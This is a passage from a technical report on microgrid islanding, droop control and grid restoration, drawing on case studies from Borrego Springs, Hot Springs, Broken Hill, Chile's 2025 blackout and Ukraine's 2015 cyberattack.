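These are minimum sizes. A battery run only between 10% and 90% of full charge needs a capacity of 4.8 / 0.8, or 6 MWh. The solar array produces just enough for an average day, so it can't refill the battery after a dark day. An array of 2 MW would produce 7.2 MWh on an average day and refill 4.8 MWh in two days, ignoring losses. In a cloudy winter week even this array would fall short, and the town would need a generator with, say, 3,900 litres of fuel for three days.

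Peaks matter as much as the daily total. A 60 kW pump motor that draws six times its normal current when it starts will briefly need more than the site's average power, so the inverter has to be far larger than 200 kW. At midday a 1.3 MW array can produce over 1 MW, and either the battery has to absorb most of it or the solar inverters have to reduce their output.

Water tanks are a cheap way to make the battery last longer. If the pumps use 80 of the 200 kW and the tanks hold enough water for a day or two, staff can leave the pumps off in bad weather, and the same battery then lasts 40 hours instead of 24.

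### Borrego Springs

Borrego Springs is a desert community in California at the end of a long transmission line. Its microgrid serves 2,500 homes and 300 businesses with a peak demand of about 14 MW, according to *Hydrogen Energy Storage System at Borrego Springs*. The utility, San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), built it in 2013 with diesel generators to set voltage and frequency. Lightning once damaged the line, and crews had to repair or replace three transmission poles. The repairs would normally have caused a 10-hour outage, but the microgrid kept the town supplied, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Borrego Springs Microgrid Averts Long Outage During Lightning Strike Repair*.

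SDG&E and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory later used a battery instead of the diesel generators to set the microgrid's voltage when islanded. Abcede, McGrath and colleagues describe in *Grid Resiliency with a 100% Renewable Microgrid* how they fitted a 1 MW, 3 MWh battery with a new inverter that follows the grid while connected and forms the voltage when islanded. A second battery of 0.5 MW follows the first. A 300 kW ultracapacitor, which delivers power very quickly but only briefly, helps with sudden load changes.

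The laboratory first connected a real inverter of the same kind to a simulated version of the town's network. SDG&E then tested the two batteries on an isolated section of line:

| Field test | Lowest frequency | Highest frequency | Fastest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned separation with a 380 kW load | 59.98 Hz | 60.01 Hz | 0.24 Hz per second |
| Reconnection | 59.98 Hz | 60.02 Hz | 0.15 Hz per second |
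| Black start | 59.73 Hz | 60.04 Hz | 2.22 Hz per second |
| Adding 400 kW | About 58.6 Hz | | 4.27 Hz per second |
| Removing 400 kW | | 60.72 Hz | 5.76 Hz per second |

Both transitions were almost imperceptible. The 400 kW steps disturbed the island more, but it kept running and its frequency returned to the target band within half a second. However, some of the town's older rooftop inverters can trip below 59.3 Hz or above 60.5 Hz. If real customers had been connected, the first step might have tripped some of those inverters, reducing the island's solar power and making the shortage worse.

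In a second series of tests, the ultracapacitor helped considerably. Adding 850 kW lowered the frequency only to about 59.6 Hz, though removing the same load still raised it to almost 60.8 Hz. SDG&E also tried a 1 MW step twice with a diesel generator running, and the generator tripped both times.

None of these tests supplied customers. No outage occurred in the town between the upgrade and the end of the project, so SDG&E could not demonstrate the new arrangement on the whole community. The microgrid controller issued every command in the field tests, so they did not establish whether staff could have done the same black start without it. In the laboratory, engineers did separate and reconnect the simulated island by hand, with loads of up to 500 kW.

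SDG&E is adding another 7 MW of batteries, with 14 MWh of storage, as the lead power source when the microgrid is islanded. SDG&E (2025) says this will let the microgrid run entirely on renewable power. The new batteries can supply half of the 14 MW peak for two hours. Beyond that, the town needs solar power, but when Abcede and colleagues wrote, its two large solar plants, of 26 and 6.3 MW, were unavailable whenever the microgrid was islanded, which left only rooftop panels. Running for days without diesel will depend on using the large plants or cutting demand, especially at night.

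### Redwood Coast and Hot Springs

The Redwood Coast microgrid, further north in California, has a longer record with real customers. Its 19 customers include an airport and a Coast Guard air station, and their combined peak demand is about 330 kW. The California Energy Commission (2026) reports that the microgrid islanded 63 times in 38 months and covered 71.8 hours of grid outages, including after a magnitude 6.4 earthquake. It disconnects and reconnects seamlessly. The average event lasted just over an hour, so this is stronger evidence that the microgrid switches reliably than that it can run islanded for long periods.

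A single feeder supplies Hot Springs, North Carolina, a town of about 500 people. Instead of adding a second feeder, the town's utility, Duke Energy, built a microgrid with 2 MW of solar and a 4.4 MW battery. SEPA (2025), an electricity industry group, says it can supply backup power for up to six hours. Duke Energy reports that in testing, the microgrid picked up the whole town's load from a black start.

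Hurricane Helene flooded the town's substation in late September 2024. The microgrid did not take over immediately because crews couldn't reach it. They got permission to cross the bridge and began work at 3 pm on 30 September, and the microgrid was ready 28 hours later. Duke Energy then coordinated with the town and the crews repairing the lines before the microgrid took over at 10:30 am on 2 October (Clean Energy Group, 2025).

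WUNC (2025), a local public radio station, reported that from then on it ran for 143.5 hours without a break. That is about 24 times its design duration. The panels recharged the battery each day, and storm damage had reduced the town's demand. Duke Energy also switched off part of the town for some of the night but kept the centre supplied throughout, according to Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *In a flood-damaged N.C. town, a microgrid had a big impact*. Supplying an undamaged town in cloudy weather would have been harder.

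### Broken Hill

Broken Hill, a mining city in the far west of New South Wales, had more local backup than Hot Springs but got much less from it. Late on 16 October 2024, a storm blew down seven towers on the only transmission line connecting the city to the main grid. The network company, Transgrid, had two old diesel-fuelled gas turbines there for such an outage. Unknown to the authorities, one was already out of service, and the other kept tripping. About 12,700 properties lost power intermittently until 31 October, according to Renew Economy (2025).

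The region's planners were counting on two backup units but effectively had one, much as in South Australia in 2016. The city also had a large new battery, designed partly for backup, but connecting it took nine days. A New South Wales parliamentary committee investigated the blackout and confirmed that the battery had not been allowed to help. Renew Economy's *We were told to stand down* reports that the committee recommended a review of the grid connection rules.

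A battery that trades on the market while connected to the grid needs a separate agreement on who may island it, which settings to use, and who directs it alongside other companies' generators. At Broken Hill, several organisations had to agree on this while customers were without power, so permission was an obstacle as well as equipment. At Borrego Springs, one utility owns the lines, batteries and diesel generators, so it can settle most of these questions internally.

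In response to the inquiry, Transgrid plans to install temporary generators as a second backup and later replace the turbines, according to its *Updates on power supply to Broken Hill*. In 2025, the Australian Energy Regulator took the company to the Federal Court over the blackout.

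## Keeping an island stable with local controls

Once a microgrid has separated from the grid, its sources have to follow every change in load and share that load among themselves. With droop control, they can share it without exchanging messages. An island that relied on commands from a central computer might fail within seconds if one came late.

### Sharing load by droop

Each source follows the rule

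f = f₀ − m × P

where f is its frequency, f₀ its frequency at no load, P its output and m the slope of the droop. Take a 100 kW and a 50 kW inverter, each set to fall by 1 Hz from no load to full load. The slopes are then 0.01 and 0.02 Hz per kW. Both have a no-load frequency of 50.5 Hz.

Connected sources settle at the same frequency, and each supplies the power its own rule sets for that frequency. Together they supply 150 kW for every hertz the frequency is below 50.5 Hz.

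| Load | Frequency | 100 kW inverter | 50 kW inverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 50.5 Hz | 0 kW | 0 kW |
| 90 kW | 49.9 Hz | 60 kW | 30 kW |
| 120 kW | 49.7 Hz | 80 kW | 40 kW |
| 150 kW | 49.5 Hz | 100 kW | 50 kW |

Suppose the load rises from 90 to 120 kW close to the smaller inverter, which at first supplies most of the increase. Its frequency falls below the other's, so its voltage wave begins to lag. Real power flows from a leading wave towards a lagging one, so the larger inverter takes over some of the load. This continues until the two frequencies match again, with the larger inverter supplying 80 kW and the smaller one 40 kW.

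The slope has to be steep enough that small errors in the settings have little effect on how the inverters share the load. If the larger inverter's no-load frequency is 0.03 Hz too high, the two split 90 kW into 61 and 29 kW, which is harmless. With slopes ten times flatter, the same error would produce a split of 70 and 20 kW. But a steeper slope makes the frequency vary more with the load.

A similar rule lowers each source's voltage as its reactive output rises. It shares reactive power less accurately, because voltage differs from place to place. In hardware tests published by ESIG, a US association for grid engineers, some grid-forming inverters also did not follow the voltage slope they were set to. The slope changed depending on whether the inverter was supplying or absorbing reactive power.

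### Frequency as a signal

Since frequency depends on load in a known way, other equipment on the island can use it to detect whether power is plentiful or scarce.

The same island could also have a 100 kW solar plant that runs at full output up to 50.5 Hz and reduces its output linearly to zero at 51.5 Hz. At midday, there is enough sun for 100 kW, but the load is 70 kW. The frequency settles at 50.62 Hz, where the plant produces 88 kW and the batteries behind the two inverters absorb 18 kW. When the batteries are full, their inverters raise their no-load frequency to 50.8 Hz. This raises the island's frequency to 50.8 Hz, so the solar plant's output falls to 70 kW and charging stops.

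The settings have to suit the inverters already on the island. Many European solar inverters start cutting output at 50.2 Hz. In this example, they would waste available solar power whenever the batteries were supplying less than 45 kW, even if the batteries had room to charge. A lower no-load frequency would avoid that.

Loads can respond to low frequency in the same way. Suppose that 30 of the island's 90 kW goes to water pumps, with a relay that disconnects them below 49.65 Hz. At night, as the batteries run down, their inverters lower the no-load frequency from 50.5 to 50.2 Hz. The island's frequency drops from 49.9 to 49.6 Hz and the pumps switch off, which raises it to 49.8 Hz. The relay should reconnect the pumps only at a higher frequency, say 50 Hz, so that they don't switch on and off all night. It also needs a short delay so that the brief dip after a load step doesn't trip it.

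However, a single number can't carry much information. The pump relay can't distinguish an empty battery from an overload, and a solar plant can't detect which of two batteries has room to charge.

### One lead unit instead of droop

Instead, one source can hold the frequency constant, as the first generator does in a black start, while the others supply fixed amounts of power. If the 100 kW inverter holds the frequency at 50 Hz and the 50 kW inverter supplies a steady 30 kW, the larger inverter covers every change in load. At a load of 140 kW, it would have to supply 110 kW and would trip, even though the smaller inverter had 20 kW to spare. Under droop, they would supply 93 kW and 47 kW.

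A constant frequency suits older equipment with narrow trip limits, and operators can more easily match it to a neighbouring island. But solar plants and loads can then no longer use frequency changes as a signal, and the island depends on one machine to hold the frequency constant. If that machine fails, the other sources can keep the island running only if they switch to droop in time and have enough spare capacity.

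Neither method is best everywhere. In *Distribution Feeder and Critical Load Blackstart and Restoration using Inverter Based Resources*, Ramasubramanian, Baker and colleagues list the choice between them among the questions planners have to study for each restoration plan. Britain's proposed requirements for local black start generators include both modes.

### Correcting the frequency

Droop leaves the frequency off target at almost every load. In the example, the island runs at 50 Hz only when it uses 75 kW. A second layer, called secondary control, removes the error by shifting the inverters' no-load frequencies. At 120 kW, raising both by 0.3 Hz brings the island from 49.7 Hz back to 50 Hz, and the inverters still supply 80 and 40 kW. If only the larger inverter makes the correction, the frequency reaches just 49.9 Hz, and the larger inverter supplies 90 kW while the smaller supplies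 30 kW.

So the inverters have to make the same correction. If each relied on its own frequency sensor, they would work against each other, as two generators with zero droop do. One source can make the whole correction, or staff can agree on settings by telephone and adjust them by hand.

Another option is for neighbouring inverters to exchange messages, with no central computer. Leaving out some weighting factors, each inverter i adjusts its correction Ωᵢ according to

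k × dΩᵢ/dt = −(fᵢ − f*) − Σ(Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ)

where f* is the target frequency, k sets the speed, and the sum runs over the neighbours j. The first term keeps changing the correction until the frequency is right. The second pulls it towards the neighbours' values, so the inverters end up with equal corrections and share the load as before.

In *Autonomous and Distributed Synchronization and Restoration of an Islanded Network of Microgrids*, Al-Karsani and Khanbaghi simulated this method on a standard model of a distribution network, divided into seven microgrids with one battery inverter each. The inverters raised their voltages from zero in half a second and ran separately until three seconds, when all the conditions for joining were met and the breakers closed. After about a second of disturbance, the seven inverters shared the load equally at 60 Hz.

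The inverters exchanged messages only once a second, but their own controls acted every 11.1 milliseconds. When the researchers doubled that interval, the network became unstable after the breakers closed. They left faults and lost messages for future work, so the simulation doesn't show how the network would behave when communication fails, which is likely in a blackout.

Correcting the frequency also removes the signal the solar plants and pumps relied on. A designer has to either let the frequency vary or find another way to signal to them when power is scarce.

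### Scheduling energy

A third layer, tertiary control, sets which batteries charge, when a diesel generator runs and how much load stays connected overnight. It needs forecasts and the state of charge of every battery, which droop control does not use.

Suppose the 100 kW inverter has a 200 kWh battery and the 50 kW inverter has a 50 kWh battery. Droop splits a 90 kW load into 60 kW and 30 kW, so the small battery is empty after an hour and 40 minutes. The large one then has to carry all 90 kW for another hour or so, with only 10 kW to spare. If the inverters supplied 72 kW and 18 kW instead, both batteries would last about two hours and 47 minutes. The total energy is the same, but the island would keep both inverters until the end.

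A local rule can achieve some of this. If the smaller inverter lowers its no-load frequency by 0.36 Hz, the outputs become 72 and 18 kW. Its controller can make this kind of adjustment without communication, based on its own battery's charge, but it can't measure how much charge the other battery has left.

| Task | Time scale | Without communication | What the island loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing changes in load | Milliseconds to seconds | Droop does it | Little, beyond inexact reactive sharing |
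| Correcting frequency | Seconds to minutes | One source or staff can do it | Equal shares, or an exact frequency |
| Scheduling energy | Minutes to days | Rules based on charge and frequency do part of it | Efficiency, battery life and fair rationing |

The losses in the last row add up over a long outage. A diesel generator may run at low output, where it burns more fuel per kWh, while a distant battery still has charge. One battery may go through deep cycles every night and wear out sooner than the rest. Relays with fixed thresholds disconnect the same customers every time, whereas a scheduler could rotate the cuts.

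NREL tested what a central controller adds by connecting real control equipment to a simulated microgrid. The controller scheduled energy for 24 hours of islanded operation, corrected frequency and kept voltages within limits, while the inverters' own controls responded to sudden changes.

### Experiments without messages

CERTS, a US research consortium, gave an early demonstration of droop between inverters at its test bed near Columbus, Ohio. Small gas-engine generators, each connected through an inverter, shared load without fast communication between them and without any source acting as a master. The microgrid could separate from the utility grid and keep running.

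AURORA, a later US project led by Siemens, went further by restarting a test grid after a complete shutdown. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Success Story—Using Renewable Microgrids to Keep the Lights On* (2023) reports that the team used 24 grid-forming inverters for the restart, then synchronised four microgrids despite short circuits and large loads on the network. The department contributed $5 million and Siemens $1.4 million.

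The project's control system had three layers. One restarted the microgrids and joined them together, and it was the only layer that worked without communication. In another, microgrids exchanged information about their condition and helped supply each other's critical loads without a control centre. The top layer forecast solar output and gave operators a view of the whole network. *Renewables Become Leader in Grid Resilience* (O'Neil, 2022) lists how to balance control that uses communication with control that doesn't among the questions the project was meant to help answer.

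The department says the system cuts restoration from hours or days to minutes. This may be true of the electrical steps on a test bed, but in a real restoration crews also need time to inspect lines and repair damage.

In *Autonomous Microgrid Restoration Using Grid-Forming Inverters and Smart Circuit Breakers*, Banerjee, Pandey and colleagues built two microgrids of six inverters each. The inverters in each group started at 20-second intervals. One microgrid supplied about 30 watts and the other about 10, at 8 volts. A breaker between them measured the voltage on both sides and closed when the waves matched. The 12 inverters then shared the combined load evenly and stayed stable when the team added more load.

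The same logic can restore loads. If only one side of a breaker is live, the breaker closes and monitors the result. In a simulation with three 10 MVA inverters, a breaker closed at seven seconds to connect a load too large for the one inverter supplying it. The frequency fell and the breaker reopened. Over the next few seconds, other breakers joined the three microgrids. The first breaker then closed again, without receiving a message that more power was available, and the load stayed connected because all three inverters now supplied it.

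In a second simulation, there was a short circuit on the line beyond one of the breakers. The breaker closed, detected the fault and opened, then did the same again eight seconds later. On a real line, each attempt could re-energize a fallen wire. The design allows the breaker to lock itself open after a failed attempt, and a utility would probably require this.

### Joining islands without messages

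A breaker that relies on local measurements needs the voltage waves on its two sides to drift past each other. If their frequencies differ by 0.1 Hz and the phase difference must be within 10 degrees, the waves align every ten seconds, and the breaker can close up to about 0.28 seconds before or after each alignment.

Droop helps when reconnecting islands, because islands with different loads normally run at different frequencies, so their voltage waves drift in and out of step. If each island corrects itself to exactly 50 Hz, the drift almost stops, and the waves may stay out of step for a long time. Al-Karsani and Khanbaghi solved this by having the inverters exchange phase angles. An operator without communication could instead leave one island's frequency slightly high until the breaker has closed.

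Burroughs and colleagues joined two battery-powered islands over a 13.2 kV line on their experimental microgrid, a more realistic test than an 8-volt bench. Staff adjusted the batteries' frequency settings until a recloser with a sync check closed automatically. Both batteries kept running and shared the load evenly. When the team forced the recloser to close with the islands' voltages 15 degrees out of phase, the peak current was about twice as high as in the synchronized closing, but neither battery tripped.

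CSIRO reports that, in simulations, an island supplied only by inverters joined stably with one supplied by conventional generators. But its newer simulations show that joining weak networks is risky, because the grid-forming inverters have to supply most of the inrush current and may reach their limits and trip.

Washington State University's *Field demonstration of networked microgrid distributed control technologies* describes how microgrid controllers jointly regulated the voltage on a working distribution network by exchanging information until they agreed. The demonstration also included a black start of a microgrid supplied entirely by inverters.

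### Britain's zone controller

Distributed ReStart, the British project on restoring the grid from local sources, was less optimistic about purely local control. It divided the network into distribution restoration zones, each with an anchor generator that makes the first voltage and other sources that provide "top-up services", such as extra energy or a fast response. In *Final Findings and Proposals for Electricity System Restoration from DERs* (2023), NESO expects most zones to need an automatic zone controller as well.

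According to the report, a zone needs one mainly when the anchor is too small to pick up the blocks of load that the local network divides into, or when the zone needs energy from other sources to supply its customers.

For small anchors, the controller provides what the project calls fast balancing. NESO puts the largest load step for conventional local generators at roughly 10 to 50% of their rating, with hydro probably at the low end. At 10%, a 13 MVA hydro unit could pick up about 1.3 MW. If the next feeder draws 4 MW, the controller can have a battery supply the other 2.7 MW within a fraction of a second and then reduce its output as the hydro unit catches up. A load bank, a set of large resistors, can do the same job. It loads the generator beforehand, and the controller disconnects part of it as the feeder comes on, so the generator's total load changes only slightly.

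Slow balancing manages energy. The controller monitors all the sources and adjusts their outputs so that the anchor can still raise or lower its own. For example, when the wind rises, the controller can take more power from a wind farm and less from the anchor.

Staffing was another reason for the controller. Simon Harrison, a member of the project's advisory panel, told Utility Week that the number of assets and the amount of information could easily overwhelm control room staff. National Grid ESO, as NESO was then called, expected that one engineer could manage a zone with the help of automation. The final report recommends at least two engineers for each zone's restoration plan.

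The project held live trials at three Scottish sites. (NESO counts the Dersalloch wind farm test as a separate demonstration.)

| Site | Anchor | What the trial achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Galloway | 13 MVA hydro unit | Energised 60 km of 132 kV line and two 240 MVA transformers; ran a stable island with two wind farms |
| Chapelcross | 60 MVA biomass generator | Energised the network up to 400 kV; synchronised with the main grid at 33 kV |
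| Redhouse | 11 MVA battery with a prototype zone controller | Ran a stable island with a solar farm; tested fast and slow balancing; rejoined the main grid |

When NESO presented the Galloway results, it described the zone controller as a later step in the project. A small hydro unit and two wind farms could therefore form a stable island without one. But this was a planned test, and staff didn't have to restore customers across a whole zone while dealing with a national blackout.

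### How far the evidence conflicts

The American and British results conflict less than they appear to, because the projects tested different things. AURORA's inverters were all programmable and grid-forming, and its team chose the loads. A British zone has to use the generators and feeders already there. Most of its wind and solar farms are grid-following, and its load comes in blocks of megawatts.

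A large grid-forming battery used as the anchor removes part of the need for fast balancing. NESO says the best batteries might accept a load step equal to their full rating, so an 11 MVA battery might pick up the 4 MW feeder on its own. Even where the anchor is a hydro unit, NESO's requirements allow a top-up source to respond to its own frequency measurement instead of a command. A battery on droop does this, but it can respond only once the frequency has begun to change, whereas a controller can prepare it before the breaker closes.

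Slow balancing is harder to do with local rules, and the two projects largely agree on this. AURORA also used messages to share energy between microgrids and forecasts to plan supply. Without such messages and forecasts, a British zone could still run, but would probably have to supply fewer customers and keep more capacity in reserve.

Sources disagree on how many ordinary inverters a small island can support. According to NESO, standard grid-following inverters typically become unstable when the network's short-circuit power is less than about three times their rating. An 11 MVA battery that meets only the project's minimum requirement supplies 11 MVA of short-circuit power, enough for less than 4 MVA of solar or wind. CSIRO's simulations suggested that the same battery could support 110 MVA. The results depend heavily on inverter tuning, so planners should use the lower figure until they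 have tested their own equipment.

Local controls can also work badly together even when batteries supply enough power quickly, as happened on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi. During one disturbance, batteries responded within 50 milliseconds and stopped the fall in frequency within 1.5 seconds, EEPower reports. But the power then oscillated 18 to 20 times a second, and about 3% of customers lost supply before the oscillation died away. Several of the plants used grid-following controls.

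The British controller does not need AI, because fixed-logic automation can do its main tasks, which are to calculate safe load blocks, send preset values and keep the sources within their limits. These tasks depend on working communication, so the project asks for communication equipment that can run for 72 hours without outside power. NESO warned during the design stage that relying more on automation could give attackers more ways in. The project also wants distribution companies to train their staff to control frequency themselves in case the automation fails.

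## Restoring the grid without the control centre's computers

When a national control room loses SCADA and EMS, its operators can no longer monitor or switch hundreds of substations remotely, whereas an engineer who takes over from a failed zone controller has only a few generators and feeders to manage. Governors, voltage regulators and relays keep working, but people have to replace the lost monitoring and remote control.

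Operators can lose the use of the control centre's computers in several ways. The control building may lose its own power supply, or the links to the substations may fail. If the substation batteries run down, the control room screens still work but show no new data. After a cyberattack, SCADA may seem to be running normally, but operators have no good reason to trust it.

### Switching by hand and reporting by voice

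In 2017 FERC staff, with NERC and its regional bodies, published a study of how eight American grid organisations would restore power without SCADA or EMS. All eight would use much the same method.

The control room first calls its black start plants, its neighbours and the regional coordinator. It sends qualified staff to the substations on the cranking paths, and some organisations also send people to substations beside large power stations or on tie-lines. At one organisation, staff at a black start plant start their unit even if nobody can reach them, but wait for the control room's instruction before connecting it to the grid.

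At each substation the crew reports breaker positions, damage and the state of the battery, then waits for instructions. The operator gives a switching order by radio or telephone, and the crew carries it out, reads the meters and reports back. Substation meters generally show amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators keep conversion tables based on

apparent power = √3 × voltage × current.

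If a crew reads 100 amperes on a 230 kV line, the line is carrying about 40 MVA, or about 36 MW at a power factor of 0.9.

| Task | With SCADA and EMS | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a breaker | Remote command | Crew on site, following spoken orders |
| Reading voltage and power | Every two to six seconds | Crew reads meters and calls in |
| Holding island frequency | Power station staff and governors | The same |
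| Synchronising islands | Instruments at the substation | The same, with specialist staff on site |
| Tracking live lines | Screen display | Coloured pens or pins on paper diagrams |
| Tracking spare capacity | Computer display | Spreadsheet or laminated form |
| Checking the next step | Earlier studies, later live analysis | Earlier studies and a model updated by hand |

The control room needs more people too. Some organisations have "pinners", who keep the paper diagrams up to date, and one has a "communicator", who sorts the incoming readings before they reach the operators. Other staff keep the log or deal with the regional coordinator so the operators can concentrate on switching.

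### The study of eight grid organisations

The study began in autumn 2016, partly in response to the attack on Ukraine's grid the year before. The team looked for organisations in different regions that had major responsibilities, used SCADA regularly and had experience of blackouts or severe storms. All eight it approached agreed to take part, and the team kept their names confidential.

The team read each organisation's restoration plans, procedures and drill results, visited the organisation, and discussed five situations with its staff, assuming in each that a blackout had already happened. In the first two, data stopped arriving from some or most substations. In the other three, the organisation lost SCADA or EMS completely, its data link to other organisations, or the control system of a generator needed for restoration.

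All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or EMS, but more slowly. They could start their black start units, then the next stations, and synchronise islands without either system. One doesn't use SCADA for its restoration steps. If the digital controls failed on the generator holding an island's frequency, another generator would take over. If operators lost the whole unit, they would build on other islands, because every plan included several.

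Losing two of the main EMS tools matters little in the first hours, because both are designed for a live network and hardly any of the network is live. The state estimator calculates the condition of the network from SCADA measurements, and contingency analysis predicts what would happen if a line or generator failed. They matter much more once islands are merging and connecting to neighbours. One organisation planned to replace them with a model that engineers would update by hand every few hours. Another was working on estimates from phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and phase angle and send the data over a separate system.

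Load pickup takes much more work. The control room, the substation crew and the power station have to coordinate every block of load, and the operator learns the result by telephone. The first survey of the grid also needs more people in the field. The participants expected the later stages to be affected most, because more companies are involved and the lack of analysis tools matters more.

Some operators might deliberately keep their islands separate for longer. If nobody knows why SCADA failed, or whether an attacker still has access, joining the islands puts a larger restored area at risk of a second blackout.

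FERC and its partners made five recommendations:

- **Voice links:** check that backup systems can handle the extra traffic when mobile and landline service is limited or absent, and practise with them.
- **Staff:** plan for enough people in the field and the control room, with food, shelter, transport and standard ways to collect readings.
- **Backup power:** supply the important substations for longer than their batteries normally last.
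- **Analysis:** prepare tools that work without SCADA or EMS, especially for the later stages.
- **Training:** practise the restoration plan without either system.

These conclusions rest on documents and interviews, not on a live test of restoring a grid without SCADA. The team also chose organisations with a reputation for competence. Most of them had never included a loss of SCADA in their restoration exercises, and the few that had found problems such as missing security escorts for field crews and forms that needed improvement. The study is therefore good evidence of how a well-prepared organisation would go about the work, but weak evidence of how long it would take or how often it would go wrong.

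### How a Chilean control centre lost its power

Chile had to restore power to the whole country with much of its SCADA unavailable. At 15:16 on 25 February 2025, protection relays wrongly tripped both circuits of a 500 kV line carrying about 1,800 MW from north to south. The grid split in two and both halves collapsed, the southern within about five seconds and the northern after about four minutes. The national grid coordinator's failure study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), reports that the grid lost all of its demand, 11,066 MW.

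The coordinator divides the grid into 17 areas, and Transelec, a large transmission company, was in charge of restoration in nine of them. Its main control centre is in a building at the Cerro Navia substation. Transelec's *Comunicaciones durante el evento ocurrido en el SEN el 25 de febrero* (2025), a letter to the coordinator, explains how that building lost its power supply.

When the substation went dead, batteries should have kept the building running until a backup generator started. The batteries could not power the SCADA system, and the generator did not start because its automatic controller had a fault. Staff began starting the generator by hand at 15:20 but restored only part of the supply. The company then tried its backup control centre at another substation, Alto Jahuel, but the SCADA software there failed to start because of a problem with its command sequence. Staff had to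 call the manufacturer in the United States. SCADA was working and connected to the coordinator again at 17:39.

The direct telephone lines to the coordinator ran through the same building and did not work reliably until 17:55. Transelec says it stayed in constant contact by mobile and satellite phone until then, but the coordinator reports that it lost communication with Transelec's control centre.

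The building at Cerro Navia housed both the main SCADA system and its backup, but the backup was no help because it shared the same power supply. A simple test of cutting power to the building would probably have exposed the faults in the batteries and the generator controller. Quanta Technology, a consultancy that audited Transelec for the coordinator, concluded that the required tests would have revealed potential weaknesses in the supply, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*. Transelec replaced the batteries two days after the blackout.

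Velar (2025), a manager at the coordinator, says in the presentation *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* that SCADA was lost for three hours. The loss lasted two hours and 23 minutes according to Transelec's times. The difference may be the time it took to regain control of the substations, which Transelec reported at 18:16, according to the coordinator's log.

Velar adds that SCADA failed at several other companies responsible for restoration areas. The Chilean regulator later fined CGE Transmisión and Engie for failing to maintain the backup installations for their SCADA systems, according to TVR's *corte de luz*. CNN Chile's *SEC posterga hasta julio alza en cuentas de luz* reports that the regulator's first fines over the blackout went to Transelec, two other transmission companies and members of the coordinator's board.

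### How much the loss delayed Chile's restoration

Transelec and the coordinator disagree about what caused the delay. The coordinator mainly blames Transelec's missing SCADA signals and poor communication, but also black start plants that didn't work as expected. Transelec replies that it had staff at the substations who could switch by hand, and that full restoration came many hours after its SCADA returned. Both had reason to defend themselves, since the regulator later fined Transelec and the coordinator's board members. The coordinator's log partly supports both accounts.

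| Place | What went wrong | Connection with lost SCADA or voice |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapacá | Transelec got the order to prepare the network at 15:44 and began at 17:00 | Direct |
| Charrúa | Operators energised a busbar without knowing the position of three breakers, and the generator tripped | Direct |
| Pan de Azúcar | Transelec was ready at 17:15 and says the next instruction never came | Possibly voice |
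| Pilmaiquén | The plant tripped four times because one company closed a line before another had opened its breakers | Poor coordination |
| Colbún | A unit was ready at 15:27, but a breaker needed for the plan would not open until 18:59 | Mainly a faulty breaker |
| Rapel | Sixteen attempts to connect units failed, eight of them after the network was ready | None apparent for the last eight |
| Pehuenche | Two units tripped four times in all, although staff followed the plan | None apparent |

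Transelec also started late in the southern Bío Bío area, at 16:44. But another company there received its order at 15:44 and didn't start until 16:40, so the loss of SCADA may not explain the whole delay. On the central coast, a third company, Chilquinta, had finished its preparations by 16:37 but had no voltage available until 20:01.

The lack of SCADA probably delayed restoration in Transelec's areas by about an hour at the beginning, and it contributed to at least one failed start. Plants that could not connect or stay running seem to have caused longer delays. At Tarapacá, the gas turbine tripped four times between 17:53 and 20:34 because it had to absorb too much reactive power when energising the busbar. Working SCADA screens would not have fixed this, though better voltage readings might have helped the operators recognise the problem sooner.

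Errors like those at Charrúa and Pilmaiquén are to be expected in manual restoration. In both cases someone closed a breaker before the network beyond it was ready. This might do little harm on a healthy grid, but it trips a small black start unit. At Charrúa, operators cleared the busbar ten minutes later, but the second attempt also failed, and they succeeded only after 20:09, with a different power station.

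Velar reports that 90% of regulated demand was back within nine hours and all demand within 24 hours. The coordinator has since ordered Transelec to have staff on site operating 13 named substations within 30 minutes whenever its SCADA is unavailable.

### Ukraine, December 2015

Crews in Ukraine restored power by hand much faster, but they had an easier task. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the systems at three distribution companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). The attackers also damaged control equipment and disrupted telephone lines to slow the recovery.

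Field staff drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, a US cybersecurity training institute whose specialists helped analyse the attack. One of the companies lost 30 substations, and its outage lasted less than three and a half hours.

The transmission grid stayed live throughout, so when a crew closed a breaker, they connected customers to a large system already running at a steady frequency. Nobody had to start a power station or limit load to small blocks. The Ukrainian restoration is therefore good evidence that crews can reach dozens of substations and switch them by hand within hours, but not that they could carry out a black start that way. The outage was also small by national standards, as E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power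 Grid* (2016) points out.

The companies' computers took far longer to recover than their customers' supply. Lee and Conway report in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies went without their automation for almost a year. An organisation that plans for only a few hours of manual working could be short of staff for months.

Lee and Conway, who both investigated the attack, credit the quick restoration largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand. E&E News reported in 2016 that the substations also still had Soviet-era manual controls, which let operators work this way. SANS warned at the time that companies more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually.

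### The Plum Island exercises

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran exercises to test how utilities would cope with a black start and a cyberattack at once. Engineers from the University of Illinois built a small working grid for them on Plum Island, New York. *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration* (Roehrs, 2020) describes three miniature utilities, each with its own cranking path, joined at 13.2 kV. Participants had to restore the paths, supply important loads and keep the grid stable while a hostile team attacked their systems.

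The seven exercises ended in October 2020, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). The early ones took place in a laboratory. Tim Yardley, who led the team that built the grid, said some of the tools under development had relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real restoration.

Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*, describes the November 2018 exercise. In the scenario, parts of the American grid had been without power for a month and the batteries at power stations and substations were flat. One of the two utilities taking part had orders to keep a disused laboratory supplied no matter what. Its staff assumed they couldn't trust the computers, so they first sent workers to operate the switches by hand, which restored power to the building. The organisers then planned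 a further simulated attack that could force the participants to start again.

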